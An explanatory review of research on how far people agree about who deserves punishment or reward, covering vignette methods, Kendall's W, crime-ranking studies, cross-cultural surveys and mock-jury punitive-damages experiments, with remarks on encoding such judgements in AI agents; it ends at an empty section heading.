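# Consistency of human moral judgements about reward and punishment, and whether they can be encoded in AI agents

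## What does it mean to deserve reward or punishment, and how is agreement about it measured?

In moral philosophy, desert is what a person merits, good or bad, because of their actions or qualities. For example, an employee who worked extra hard over a holiday weekend deserves a bonus, and a criminal who inflicted great harm on innocent people deserves a harsh penalty. *Desert and merit* (Miller, 1998) describes the common view that good deeds and admirable qualities deserve praise, honours and rewards, while antisocial behaviour deserves blame and punishment. For decades, psychologists and legal scholars have asked people for such judgements and compared their answers.

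Some proposals for machine ethics assume that people's judgements about who deserves reward or punishment are regular enough to build into an AI agent, either as a written rule or as a model trained on examples. If these judgements vary from person to person, or shift with details that shouldn't matter, the builder has to choose which ones the agent will follow. In machine learning, "reward" also means a number that the training process pushes a system to increase, which is more safely called a "reward signal". A system can receive a high reward signal without deserving anything.

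Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation between three things. The formula in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the subject, M the treatment, and B the desert base, the fact about the subject that supports the claim. Much of the controversy concerns B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desert* gives the example of an employee who is hard-working, productive and loyal, and who also needs more money because of health problems in his family. People may all agree that he deserves a raise and still disagree about why. A questionnaire that asked only about the raise would record full agreement, yet the same respondents might disagree about an equally loyal employee without that need.

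Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules of some institution. If a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild, the law entitles that grandchild to the money, though a poor and respectful grandchild may deserve at least some of it. Desert also generally depends on what someone has already done. Punishing an innocent man might have good consequences, but he still would not deserve it. Designers of AI systems, by contrast, choose a reward signal for its effect on what the system does next. Some philosophers add that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. Diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food are a counterexample, because they deserve compensation for something they did not bring about, but the condition fits most ordinary cases of reward and punishment.

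### Four questions that studies often mix

A questionnaire respondent can make at least four judgements about an actor: whether the act was wrong, whether the actor is to blame for it (or to praise, if it was good), whether the actor deserves a sanction or reward, and how much. The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a similar distinction within desert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people fundamentally deserve attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and that grades, prizes and penalties are fitting ways to express them.

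*Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological literature by Malle (2021), distinguishes judgements of wrongness from judgements of blame. In his account, people apply "wrong" to intentional acts that violate a moral norm. Of 100 randomly drawn uses of "morally wrong" in a large corpus of American English, only one referred to behaviour that was arguably unintentional. Blame applies to the person, and people also blame others for accidents that they could and should have prevented. If a cyclist never checks her brakes and accidentally hits a pedestrian, it sounds odd to call the collision morally wrong, but natural to say that she is to blame.

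Punishment is a step beyond blame. Malle lists ways researchers have measured punishment, including asking how much of it someone deserves, asking for recommended fines or jail sentences, and letting people mix hot chili powder into another person's drink. Blame does not always lead to punishment. In economic games where players can take money from someone who treated them unfairly, they take less if they can also send a note of disapproval. Malle leaves positive judgements, such as those about praise and reward, out of his review and notes that researchers study them far less often.

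It is unsettled how well respondents keep these questions apart. Malle and colleagues (2015) found some evidence that they do in an experiment on the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. When asked whether switching was permissible, 65% of one group said yes. If "morally wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called switching wrong, but 49% did. However, two other teams whose work Malle reviews found nearly the same ratings whether they asked about wrongness, blame or permissibility. Malle suspects their method produced this result, since rating scales and a focus on acts already performed could both have led respondents to treat the questions as one.

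In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery asked each respondent to judge the same case separately for wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. Answers about punishment differed clearly from the rest, but answers about wrongness and blame did not detectably differ. Some studies average blame and punishment into one score, and so probably combine two different judgements. The distinction between wrongness and blame is less clear, and may appear only in cases such as accidents, where one of the two words fits badly.

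### Vignettes, one at a time or side by side

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that respondents read and judge. The researcher writes several versions that differ only in one or more features, so any difference in the answers must come from those features. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) describes a hiring study that varied five features of a job applicant, each with two possible values. This makes 32 possible applicants, and if a respondent rates all of them, the researcher can work out how much each feature affects that person's judgement.

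A researcher with two versions of a case can show each respondent only one and compare the groups (a between-person design), or show everybody both (a within-person design). Mixed designs give different groups different sets of cases. List (2025) notes in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that experimental economists have traditionally preferred between-person designs. The choice of design can decide the result, as it did with a case used by Kneer and Machery. Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub, leaves for five minutes and returns to find him drowned. Beth does exactly the same but finds her son standing where she left him. Among 196 respondents who each read about only one mother, those who read about Anna judged the mother's conduct more harshly than those who read about Beth. The pattern changed when another 95 respondents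 read both stories and rated the mothers one after the other. In within-person experiments like this one, the vast majority of respondents found the mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong.

Aguinis and Bradley are wary of the single vignette, because a respondent who sees only one case has no reference point for choosing, say, a five on a seven-point scale, and may not express their true judgement. Showing versions side by side makes the difference between them obvious, however, and some respondents may even out their ratings to look fair. The side-by-side design also resembles some real decisions more than others. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) note in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that juries typically assess one case in isolation, and that lawyers may not even tell them about awards in other cases, whereas a judge is more likely to have a range of cases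 in view. Neither design is correct in general, so a finding about what people think someone deserves is incomplete unless it is reported with the design that produced it.

Both designs use hypothetical cases, so a severe answer has no consequences for the respondent. Aguinis and Bradley also doubt that a written scenario can reproduce the pressures of a high-stakes decision. In one experiment in Malle's review, about 40% of people said they would later punish an unfair player, but far fewer did when they could avoid it. Vignettes therefore measure judgements of desert much better than they predict who will act on them.

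### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency in moral judgements can mean three things. The first is agreement between people, where different respondents give the same answer to the same case. The second is response stability, where one person gives the same answer when shown the same case again. Researchers test stability by repeating the questionnaire after an interval or by hiding duplicate cases in it; Aguinis and Bradley cite a recommendation to include four or five duplicates when each respondent judges many cases. The third is where a person treats two cases alike when they differ only in something irrelevant, such as the offender's name.

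Sunstein and colleagues describe a close relative of that last kind, which they call coherence and explicitly separate from social consensus. They test whether judgements that someone made separately, each sensible on its own, still make sense together. The judgements fail if people feel a need to revise them once they see the whole set.

Judgements can fully satisfy some of these properties and still fail another. Suppose every respondent gives Anna a severe punishment and Beth none, and answers the same way a month later. Agreement between people and response stability are then both perfect, yet the mothers did the same thing and only luck separates them. Someone who holds that people answer only for what they control will call the respondents inconsistent, while someone who thinks a child's death changes what a person deserves will reply that the two cases differ in a way that matters.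 Researchers must decide which differences are irrelevant before they can count inconsistencies of this sort, and that decision is itself a moral judgement. Agreement between people and response stability are easier to measure because they require no such decision.

### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two respondents give the same answer. It can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Suppose two people judge the same 100 offenders and each say "deserves punishment" for 90 of them. If they had each picked those 90 independently and at random, they would be expected to agree on 82 cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two people agree on 86 cases, that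 is 4 above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is only 0.22. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa in its basic form suits answers that fall into categories. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. Spearman's version of it uses only the rank order of the cases. To describe a whole group of people who have each ranked the same cases, there is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or Kendall's W. In the notation of ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance*, with the denominator multiplied out, it is

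W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of judges and n the number of cases. To find S, add up the ranks that each case received, subtract the mean of these totals from each one, square the differences and sum them. Judges who agree pile their low ranks on some cases and their high ranks on others, so the totals spread out and S grows. When they disagree the ranks cancel, and the totals bunch around the mean.

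For example, three judges might rank four offences from least (1) to most (4) deserving of punishment. Judges A and B give the same order, and judge C swaps the last two.

| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Rank total | Difference from mean (7.5) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstaying a parking meter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| Shoplifting a coat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
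| Burgling an empty house | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Beating a stranger | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The squares sum to S = 41, so W = (12 × 41) / (9 × 60) = 492/540, or 0.91. If all three judges had agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and S would have been 45, the largest possible value for three judges and four cases. W is S divided by this maximum, here 41/45, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If a judge ranks two cases equal, both receive the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and the denominator needs a small correction.

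*Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005), a statistics article for ecologists, gives a formula that helps interpret W. If r is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of m judges, then W = ((m − 1)r + 1)/m. In the example the three correlations are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which again gives W = 0.91. The formula also shows that, for the same average correlation below 1, W is higher when there are fewer judges. Two judges with uncorrelated rankings score 0.5, not 0, and three judges with an average correlation of zero score 0.33. With hundreds of judges, W is practically the same as r.

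A single W also does not show who dissents. In Legendre's worked example, the "judges" are four species of mite, and each species' abundance provides a ranking of ten sites. W is 0.44, and a permutation test, which compares this value with those from thousands of random reshufflings of the ranks, narrowly rejects the hypothesis that the four rankings are independent. Yet one species correlates negatively with the other three on average. A statistically significant W therefore shows only that some judges agree with some others. The size of W is what counts, and for any use that has to respect minorities, it is worth looking at the individual judges too.

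For reward and punishment, the most important limitation of W is that it ignores amounts. If a harsh judge sentences the four offenders in the table to one, five, ten and twenty years, and a lenient judge gives them a day, a week, a month and a year, the judges have ranked the cases identically and W is exactly 1. An ordinary correlation can also miss the difference, since it is perfect when one judge always gives ten times the sentence of the other. Agreement on the order of cases (ordinal agreement) therefore needs separate treatment from agreement on amount. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) cites a W of 0.95 for rankings of 24 crime scenarios, which measures agreement on order. Robinson's *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* acknowledges that people can agree on the relative blameworthiness of a set of offenders without agreeing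 on the specific sentence for each.

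## How far do people agree on who deserves more punishment?

Legal scholars long doubted that people agree even on how to rank cases. In 1992 the legal theorist David Dolinko asked readers to rank six crimes by seriousness: an attempted home burglary, insider trading, a death caused by negligent driving, the bribery of a mine-safety inspector, possession of a small amount of cocaine, and a cross-burning outside the home of a black family who had just moved into a white neighbourhood. He did not find it credible that all six could be ranked on a single scale. Jones and colleagues quote him and other sceptics but disagree with them, at least about serious wrongdoing. Their most striking evidence is an experiment by two of them, the law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban.

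### The ranking of 24 crimes

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban asked respondents to rank 24 short scenarios, each on a separate card, by how much punishment the offender deserved. The offences included theft, fraud, assault, burglary, robbery, kidnapping, rape, several kinds of homicide, and torture. Some scenarios also involved self-defence, provocation, duress, a mistake or mental illness, so respondents could not rank them by the name of the crime alone. According to Robinson in *Criminal Law's Core Principles* (2021), offences of these kinds make up 94.9% of those committed in the United States.

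Agreement was very high. Ranking 24 cards means comparing 276 pairs of cards, and according to Robinson, respondents agreed on 96% of them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everybody gives the same ranking, was 0.95. Jones and colleagues add that respondents had little difficulty with the task, although most researchers would have thought it too hard for many of them.

Of the respondents, 64% were women, 91% were white and about 94% had at least a four-year college degree, so they were not a cross-section of Americans. More than half had a master's, doctoral or professional degree. Robinson describes the agreement as holding across demographic groups, but a sample with so few non-white or less educated people is weak evidence for that. He and Kurzban repeated the study online and again found what he calls an extraordinarily high level of agreement, although they had expected the online format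 to add a good deal of noise.

Jones and colleagues compare the 0.95 with results from other tasks to show how high it is. People who compare the brightness of groups of spots reach about the same figure. Travel magazine readers who rank eight destinations by attractiveness typically reach 0.52, and economists who ranked the top twenty journals in their field reached only 0.095. The comparison with journals is not quite fair, because the top twenty are all good and economists had to make fine distinctions, whereas the crimes ranged from a shop clerk shortchanging a customer to murder and torture. The journal figure also depends heavily on the length of the list. For the top ten journals, W was 0.396, which Jones and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

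### Cases outside the core

Robinson and Kurzban call the area of high agreement the "core" of wrongdoing, which consists of physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. According to Orin Kerr's 2010 review of the article for Jotwell, a second experiment tested where agreement ends by asking respondents to rank 12 scenarios about crimes that Americans argue over in public, such as drunk driving, drug offences, prostitution and late-term abortion. This time respondents disagreed widely about which of these crimes were more serious and how they compared with traditional offences.

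In Robinson, Jones and Kurzban's *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (2010), some respondents would assign no criminal liability for acts that were crimes under the law of the time: 21.9% for marijuana use, 23.4% for prostitution and 42.2% for bestiality. Disagreement about whether an act is wrong also affects how people rank it against other crimes. Someone who sees nothing wrong with prostitution will rank it below the pettiest theft, while someone who finds it degrading may rank it above a burglary. Reading the scenario more carefully will not resolve their disagreement.

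Robinson and colleagues describe a continuum in which people agree almost unanimously on a small core of issues and disagree more the further an issue is from that core. The book chapter *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) takes the same view and gives two reasons why people can look more divided than they are. If a scenario is ambiguous, respondents may imagine different facts and so judge different cases. And if some respondents are harsher overall, the differences between their sentences can hide their agreement on how the cases rank. Robinson believes that his studies never reached the limits of agreement within the core, though he accepts that limits must exist.

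People who agree on the order can also disagree about where punishment should begin. In one deliberately borderline scenario of the 24, someone takes food away from an "all you can eat" buffet against the rules. Respondents disagreed about whether this should be a crime but ranked it in nearly the same place. A machine that had learned the ranking perfectly therefore could not determine from it whether to punish the person at the buffet.

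### Comparisons between countries

The best-known early evidence from outside the United States comes from a 1976 study by the criminologist Graeme Newman. He questioned 2,360 people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which he chose because he expected their cultures to differ in important ways. Respondents rated several serious offences on a 12-point scale. According to Robinson, Newman found considerable agreement on how much punishment each act deserved, and "general agreement in ranks across all countries".

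This supports the idea that the order of serious crimes is not specific to one culture. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because Newman's table gives country averages, which could match even if people within each country disagreed a great deal. Jones and colleagues also caution that people in different cultures may agree that an act is wrong, and even how serious it is, yet differ over whether the state, the family or someone else should deal with it. Asking about official punishment can therefore make cultures look further apart than asking about seriousness would.

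*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study of milder offences and informal penalties, which surveyed 22,863 students and non-students in 57 countries. Each respondent read or watched ten scenarios. In one, someone broke a cooperative norm over a shared resource. Four described behaviour that was merely out of place, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. The other five described a response that might be too harsh, such as physically confronting someone over an insult. For each scenario, respondents rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and then how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark to the person, gossip about them, avoid them in future or do nothing.

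Eriksson and colleagues preregistered a hypothesis that people everywhere would find a sanction more fitting when they thought the behaviour less appropriate. This held for confrontation, avoidance and gossip in every society they studied, so people in all of them agreed that worse behaviour warrants more disapproval.

The preferred form of disapproval differed between countries. Eriksson and colleagues found signs that societies trade one sanction for another, rather than some societies accepting all sanctions more readily or attitudes to different sanctions being unrelated. In countries where people rated physical confrontation and avoidance as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. A country's attitude to a particular sanction also stayed fairly consistent across kinds of violation, so these differences were not just reactions to one odd scenario. Someone designing a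 machine to respond appropriately to bad manners could rely on the general rule about worse behaviour, but would need to know the country before choosing between rebuking the offender and telling a third party.

These data come from convenience samples, people whom the researchers could easily reach, so the respondents may not represent their countries. They also judged whether a reaction was appropriate, which is not quite the same as whether the offender deserved it. For example, shouting at someone during a funeral may be inappropriate even if he deserves it.

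Cultures can also differ over how bad a minor offence is. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. The Chinese respondents saw people who behaved uncivilly as more immoral than the British respondents did, and reported more social control over them. They also felt more discomfort around such people, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in judgement. Taken with Newman's findings on serious crimes, these results on everyday incivility fit Robinson's view that agreement weakens away from the core. They do not show where the weakening begins, because no study here asked the same people about the whole range of offences.

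### The dispute over the core

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) argued that the claim of a shared core leaves out most of what people disagree about. They gave the name "punishment naturalism" to the view that people broadly share detailed intuitions about most forms of crime, and that evolutionary psychology best explains why. They objected that this view ignores research showing deep disagreement over which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Under their alternative, "punishment realism", people's intuitions about wrongdoing are deep and lasting but depend on social norms, which vary between groups and over time.

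Many of Braman, Kahan and Hoffman's examples come from inside the supposed core. *A Core of Agreement* (2010), their closing reply in the exchange, recalls that Americans are divided over whether a battered woman who kills her husband in his sleep is a murderer, and over a man who could easily run from an attacker but stands his ground and kills him. They are also divided over whether a male student who persists in intercourse with a woman who repeatedly objects is a rapist. Property crime raises similar disputes about squatters and about sharing digital copies of songs with friends. People in these disputes may all condemn murder, rape and theft, but they disagree about which acts those words cover.

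Robinson and colleagues replied that their critics had misread them. They define the core as whatever people of different backgrounds highly agree on, and had never claimed that it includes every case of violence, theft or fraud. They built their 24 scenarios only from principles they already knew had nearly unanimous support. One is that injuring a person is worse than damaging property. Another is that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly, which is worse than causing it negligently. For deception, they chose a clerk who shortchanges a customer because almost everyone expects correct change, whereas expectations about other bargains vary.

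Robinson and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes a clock radio from a car. People roughly agree on what a clock radio is worth. If he takes the ashes of the owner's father instead, people will agree less about how blameworthy he is, because people and cultures value ashes very differently. Robinson and colleagues don't think this threatens the core of shared judgements, because a disputed fact lowers agreement about the case that contains it and leaves the agreement about clock radios intact.

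Part of the claim is true by definition, because the core is defined as whatever people agree on. The useful question is which cases belong to it, and the 2010 answer is narrower than the 2007 one. The abstract of the 2007 article describes intuitions about aggression, taking and deception as shared across demographics and cultures. The 2010 core includes only those cases of these wrongs that have no disputed feature, though Robinson and colleagues say they would feel comfortable extending it well beyond the 24 scenarios.

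Still, the choice of cases did not guarantee the agreement found in the ranking experiment. The two principles above settle the comparison when one offender both does more harm and has worse intentions, but not when one does more harm and the other has worse intentions. For example, the cards included both negligent homicide and robbery, and the principles do not determine which is worse. Respondents had to weigh harm against intentions, and they could have done so in very different ways. Their rankings show that, for these cards at least, they mostly weighed the two similarly.

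Another disputed example is a person who steals a bus ticket to reach a friend's wedding. Braman and colleagues cited it as a case that Americans and Indians see differently, with Indians giving more weight to the duty to a friend. Robinson and colleagues accept that this may be so, but argue that both groups think stealing is wrong and disagree only about whether the wedding is important enough to justify it. Braman and colleagues doubt that judgements divide so neatly. They cite the psychologist Mark Alicke, who has found that people adjust their perceptions of causation, intention and harm to fit their norms. Their own research found that people with different values disagreed about how culpable a driver was for trying to escape the police in a high-speed chase. If values affect what people see in an event, people can share a rule against reckless driving and still disagree about who has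 broken it.

Researchers who use vignettes usually tell respondents the facts, such as that the clerk knew the change was short or that the attacker was about to strike. Respondents then only have to rank the offences, whereas a jury, or an AI agent watching events unfold, first has to decide what happened. The high agreement on Robinson and Kurzban's cards is only about the ranking, and the evidence from Braman and colleagues suggests that much real disagreement is about what happened.

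Robinson and colleagues also challenged the critics to produce the same high agreement on the contested scenarios, such as those about drugs and prostitution. They wrote that this should be possible if nothing separates core cases from the rest, but they did not believe anyone could do it. Braman and colleagues, who had argued that people disagree over what counts as an instance of a core offence, replied that the challenge was irrelevant to that point, and neither side ran the experiment.

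By the end of the exchange, Braman and colleagues accepted that the core "definitely measures something on which diverse people agree". Robinson and colleagues accepted that people disagree about the relative blameworthiness of many offenders, and about what should be a crime at all. The two sides still disagreed about whether the core is of any practical use. Robinson and colleagues argued that views shared by people with such different lives must be hard to change, so they advised legal reformers not to waste effort fighting core intuitions and to draw on them instead, for instance by stressing the violence in domestic violence. Braman and colleagues replied that nobody is seriously trying to reform the parts of criminal law on which everyone agrees. They also pointed out that Robinson and colleagues gave advice on rape law, where both sides say that opinion is divided.

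The two sides also disagree about where the shared intuitions come from, though both firmly reject genetic determinism. In *Intuitions of Punishment*, Jones and Kurzban (2010) think it more likely that humans have an evolved system specialised for acquiring these intuitions than that people pick them up through general learning. They compare this to how children everywhere learn to speak, probably with the help of specialised mechanisms in the brain, but learn the language of the people around them. Intuitions of justice would likewise need social input and could vary. Their theory predicts high agreement on the three kinds of core wrong, and that these intuitions will be harder to change than most. Braman and colleagues consider such evolutionary explanations either wrong or too vague to test. Jones and Kurzban reply that punishment realism is also too vague, since it predicts only that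 people will sometimes agree and sometimes not, but they concede that present evidence does not rule out general learning. The dispute makes little difference to the question of how far people agree, because the rankings are the same whichever explanation is right.

### What a high W can hide

Even for the core cases, a W of 0.95 is compatible with some disagreement about the order of neighbouring cases. W depends on squared differences in rank, so swapping two such cases barely lowers it, while ranking a murder below a petty theft lowers it a lot.

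Suppose that 24 cases come in twelve close pairs, such as two similar burglaries or two similar assaults, with a clear gap between one pair and the next. One judge ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A second judge reverses each close pair and gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. They disagree on every close call. But each case differs by only one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to just 24. Spearman's correlation is then

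r = 1 − (6 × 24) / (24³ − 24) = 1 − 144/13,800 = 0.990

and for two judges W is halfway between this and 1, which is 0.995. The number of judges does not help to expose the problem. If a thousand people took part and half of them held each order, W would still be 0.995.

Judges can differ much more than this and still get a high score. The members of a large group could agree only on how to sort the 24 cases into equal levels of seriousness, and each order the cases within a level at random. The table gives such a group's W and the average share of the 276 pairs on which two members would agree.

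| What the group agrees on | W | Pairs ranked alike by two members |
|---|---|---|
| Eight levels of three cases | 0.99 | 96% |
| Six levels of four cases | 0.97 | 93% |
| Four levels of six cases | 0.94 | 89% |
| Three levels of eight cases | 0.89 | 85% |

A group that agreed only on four broad levels would thus come very close to Robinson and Kurzban's W of 0.95. Their respondents probably agreed more than that, since they agreed on 96% of pairwise judgements and such a group would agree on only 89%. But if they had disagreed only about cases ranked close together, 96% agreement would normally go with a W of about 0.99. The lower W suggests that some respondents ranked a few cases far from where others did, though we can't tell from either figure which cases these were.

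W depends as much on the spread of the cases as on the judges. If the two judges who reverse each close pair rank only the first four cases, W falls from 0.995 to 0.80, even though their judgements of those cases are unchanged. If they rank only the first two, W is 0. This is another reason to be cautious about the comparison with economists, who ranked journals from the top of their field. A fairer comparison would either replace the cases with 24 burglaries or have the economists rank journals that ran from the most respected to the worthless.

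The same arithmetic applies to testing a computer model against human rankings. Suppose a model sorts 24 offences into the same four levels as a person, but does no better than guessing at the order within each level. Its ranking would still have an average correlation of 0.94 with the person's. To find out whether the model can tell a more serious burglary from a less serious one, a tester would need to check that people agree with each other on pairs of similar cases, then compare the model's answers with theirs.

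## Why do people who agree on the ranking disagree on the amount?

Courts must decide how many years an offender serves or how many dollars a company pays, and a ranking of offences does not settle either. US juries face this problem when they set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) tested whether people who agree about how badly a company behaved also agree about what it should pay. Exxon, which was facing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, funded the study.

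### One set of cases, three scales

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a less technical account of the same experiment. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Each person read ten vignettes in which a customer sued a firm over an injury and had already won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the firm and, in four vignettes, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the firm should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars, with no upper limit.

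To estimate what juries would do, the researchers drew twelve answers at random for each version and took the median as the verdict. They drew a new "jury" for every version, as happens in real courts, which gave them a set of 28 verdicts. They built 60 such sets for each scale and correlated every pair of sets. A correlation near 1 would mean that the pattern of verdicts would hardly change if new juries retried all 28 cases.

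| Scale | Correlation between sets, 12-person juries | Correlation between sets, 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0–6) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment (0–6) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The vignette that received the harshest ratings involved a severely injured plaintiff called Joan and a large firm. The median verdict was $2 million, but the 95% range for simulated juries was $500,000 to $15 million.

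Individuals agreed with each other less than these juries did, because a median of twelve answers smooths out individual differences. Feigenson's (2003) review of this research, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, gives the correlation between individuals' punishment ratings as 0.50 to 0.60. He also disputes the researchers' description of 0.42 as "quite weak", since law school admission tests predict first-year grades about equally well. But the tests and grades measure different things, whereas these juries answered the same question about the same cases, so it is reasonable to expect their answers to correlate more strongly.

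### A scale without a unit

Sunstein and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from the psychology of measurement. The 0–6 scales are labelled in words at both ends, whereas a dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no top. Psychologists use similar open-ended scales for the loudness of sounds, and normally give everyone the same reference point, or "modulus", by telling them to call one particular sound, say, 5. Without a modulus, people choose their own. One listener might call a sound 200 and another call it 10. If the first then calls a louder sound 500, the second will probably call it about 25, because people tend to preserve ratios even when their units differ.

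Suppose two respondents, A and B, give three firms the same punishment ratings, but B's unit is ten times as large.

| Case | Rating by both A and B | A's award | B's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Serious | 4 | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Very serious | 5 | $800,000 | $8,000,000 |

A's and B's awards correlate perfectly when they judge the same cases, but can end up in the wrong order when they judge different ones. If B decides the mild case and A the very serious one, the firm that behaved better pays $1 million and the firm that behaved worse pays $800,000, even though A and B agree completely on the ranking. The dollar correlation in the experiment was so low because each simulated jury applied its own dollar scale to a single case.

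Two further results support this explanation. Simulated juries' punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's median dollar awards better than simulated juries' dollar awards did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.69). So the dollar awards seem to reflect much the same judgement as the ratings, with a lot of noise added. In an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues that Sunstein and colleagues cite, awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people first learned the average award for that type of injury or saw a few examples.

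Some of the spread in dollar amounts could be real disagreement about how much a firm ought to suffer, not just difficulty expressing punishment in money. Two people may both answer 5 out of 6 when one has a much harsher penalty in mind, and the scale would not show the difference. A scale with a top also forces answers closer together. Feigenson points out that two people would be expected to agree more on such a scale than on an open-ended one, even if they shared no moral view.

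### Discussion makes the spread worse

Real jurors talk to each other, and *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether discussion pulls extreme awards towards the middle. The study used over 500 mock juries, made up of more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors first recorded a private judgement, either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or an amount in dollars. They then met in groups of six and had to reach a unanimous verdict.

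On the rating scale, discussion made lenient groups more lenient and severe groups more severe. When groups decided in dollars, discussion raised awards, which the researchers call a "severity shift". Among juries that awarded anything, 83% awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand. In 27% of cases, the verdict was at least as high as the highest private award in the group. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) describes a jury that settled on $15 million after three members had privately chosen $10 million and the others $200,000, $300,000 and $2 million.

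The awards also became less predictable. Across the five cases of medium severity, the median jury awarded $800,000, but a tenth of juries awarded $140,000 or less and another tenth awarded $11.2 million or more. Some of that gap comes from differences between the five cases, but both extremes were further out, relative to the median, than in simulated juries that averaged six private awards.

The researchers attribute the severity shift mainly to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which whoever argues for punishing a company more has the advantage, and the dollar scale has no upper limit. Feigenson suggests more charitably that jurors may hear good reasons for punishment that they hadn't considered, and sensibly revise their awards. That could justify higher awards, but not greater differences between juries that heard the same evidence. One likely cause of those differences is that discussion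 gives the members of each jury a common unit that other juries don't share.

### Are real awards predictable?

The strongest evidence against this account comes from actual trials. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997) examined a year of jury verdicts from 45 populous American counties. They found a strong correlation between punitive and compensatory awards in the same case, and found the same in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois. In *The Relation Between Punitive and Compensatory Awards*, Eisenberg, Hans and Wells (2006) combined ordinary verdicts with two collections of very large ones. Compensation alone explained more than half of the variation in punitive awards. In the model that corrected for the extra very large cases, a tenfold increase in compensation was associated with roughly a 7.5-fold increase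 in the punitive award.

Both amounts in that analysis are logarithms, which is normal for data of this kind. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $100,000 to $1 million is the same size as the step from $1 million to $10 million, so a few enormous awards don't dominate the results. In their reply to the 1997 study, Sunstein and colleagues agreed that the logarithms of awards are fairly predictable and saw no conflict with their own experiment, but they objected that "defendants and plaintiffs live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". For example, if a model predicts an award of $1 million and is wrong by half a unit on a base-ten logarithmic scale, the firm may pay $316,000 or $3.16 million.

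The two lines of research also differ in whether compensation varied between cases. In the experiment, it was $200,000 in every vignette, so respondents could not use it to tell one case from another. Real juries set compensation for each case before they decide on punishment, and they can scale the punishment from it, so compensation may supply part of the missing reference point. Sunstein and colleagues accept that such anchors can make awards more predictable, but suggest that this one is arbitrary if the award is meant to deter, because compensation does not show how likely the firm was to escape liability.

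Trial records rarely show what two juries would do with the same case, but one pair of lawsuits comes close. An Alabama jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose new BMW had been repainted without his knowledge. In a nearly identical suit by another customer, the jury awarded similar compensation but no punitive damages. Feigenson warns against reading too much into this, because the second jury may have decided the conduct did not meet the legal test for punishment. He still calls the variability in the experiments "undeniable".

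Exxon's funding has hurt the reputation of the experiments. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the company's support for research on punitive damages as an apparent effort to undermine the award against it. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice David Souter wrote of the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards, but in a footnote he declined to rely on the mock-jury studies because Exxon had partly paid for them, according to ABA Journal's *Souter’s ‘Great Mystery Footnote’ Disses Exxon-Funded Research*. The funding is a good reason to check the work closely, especially the claim that juries are unfit to set awards. It matters less for the contrast between the scales, which fits what psychologists already knew about judgements of light and sound.

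### Judges face the same problem

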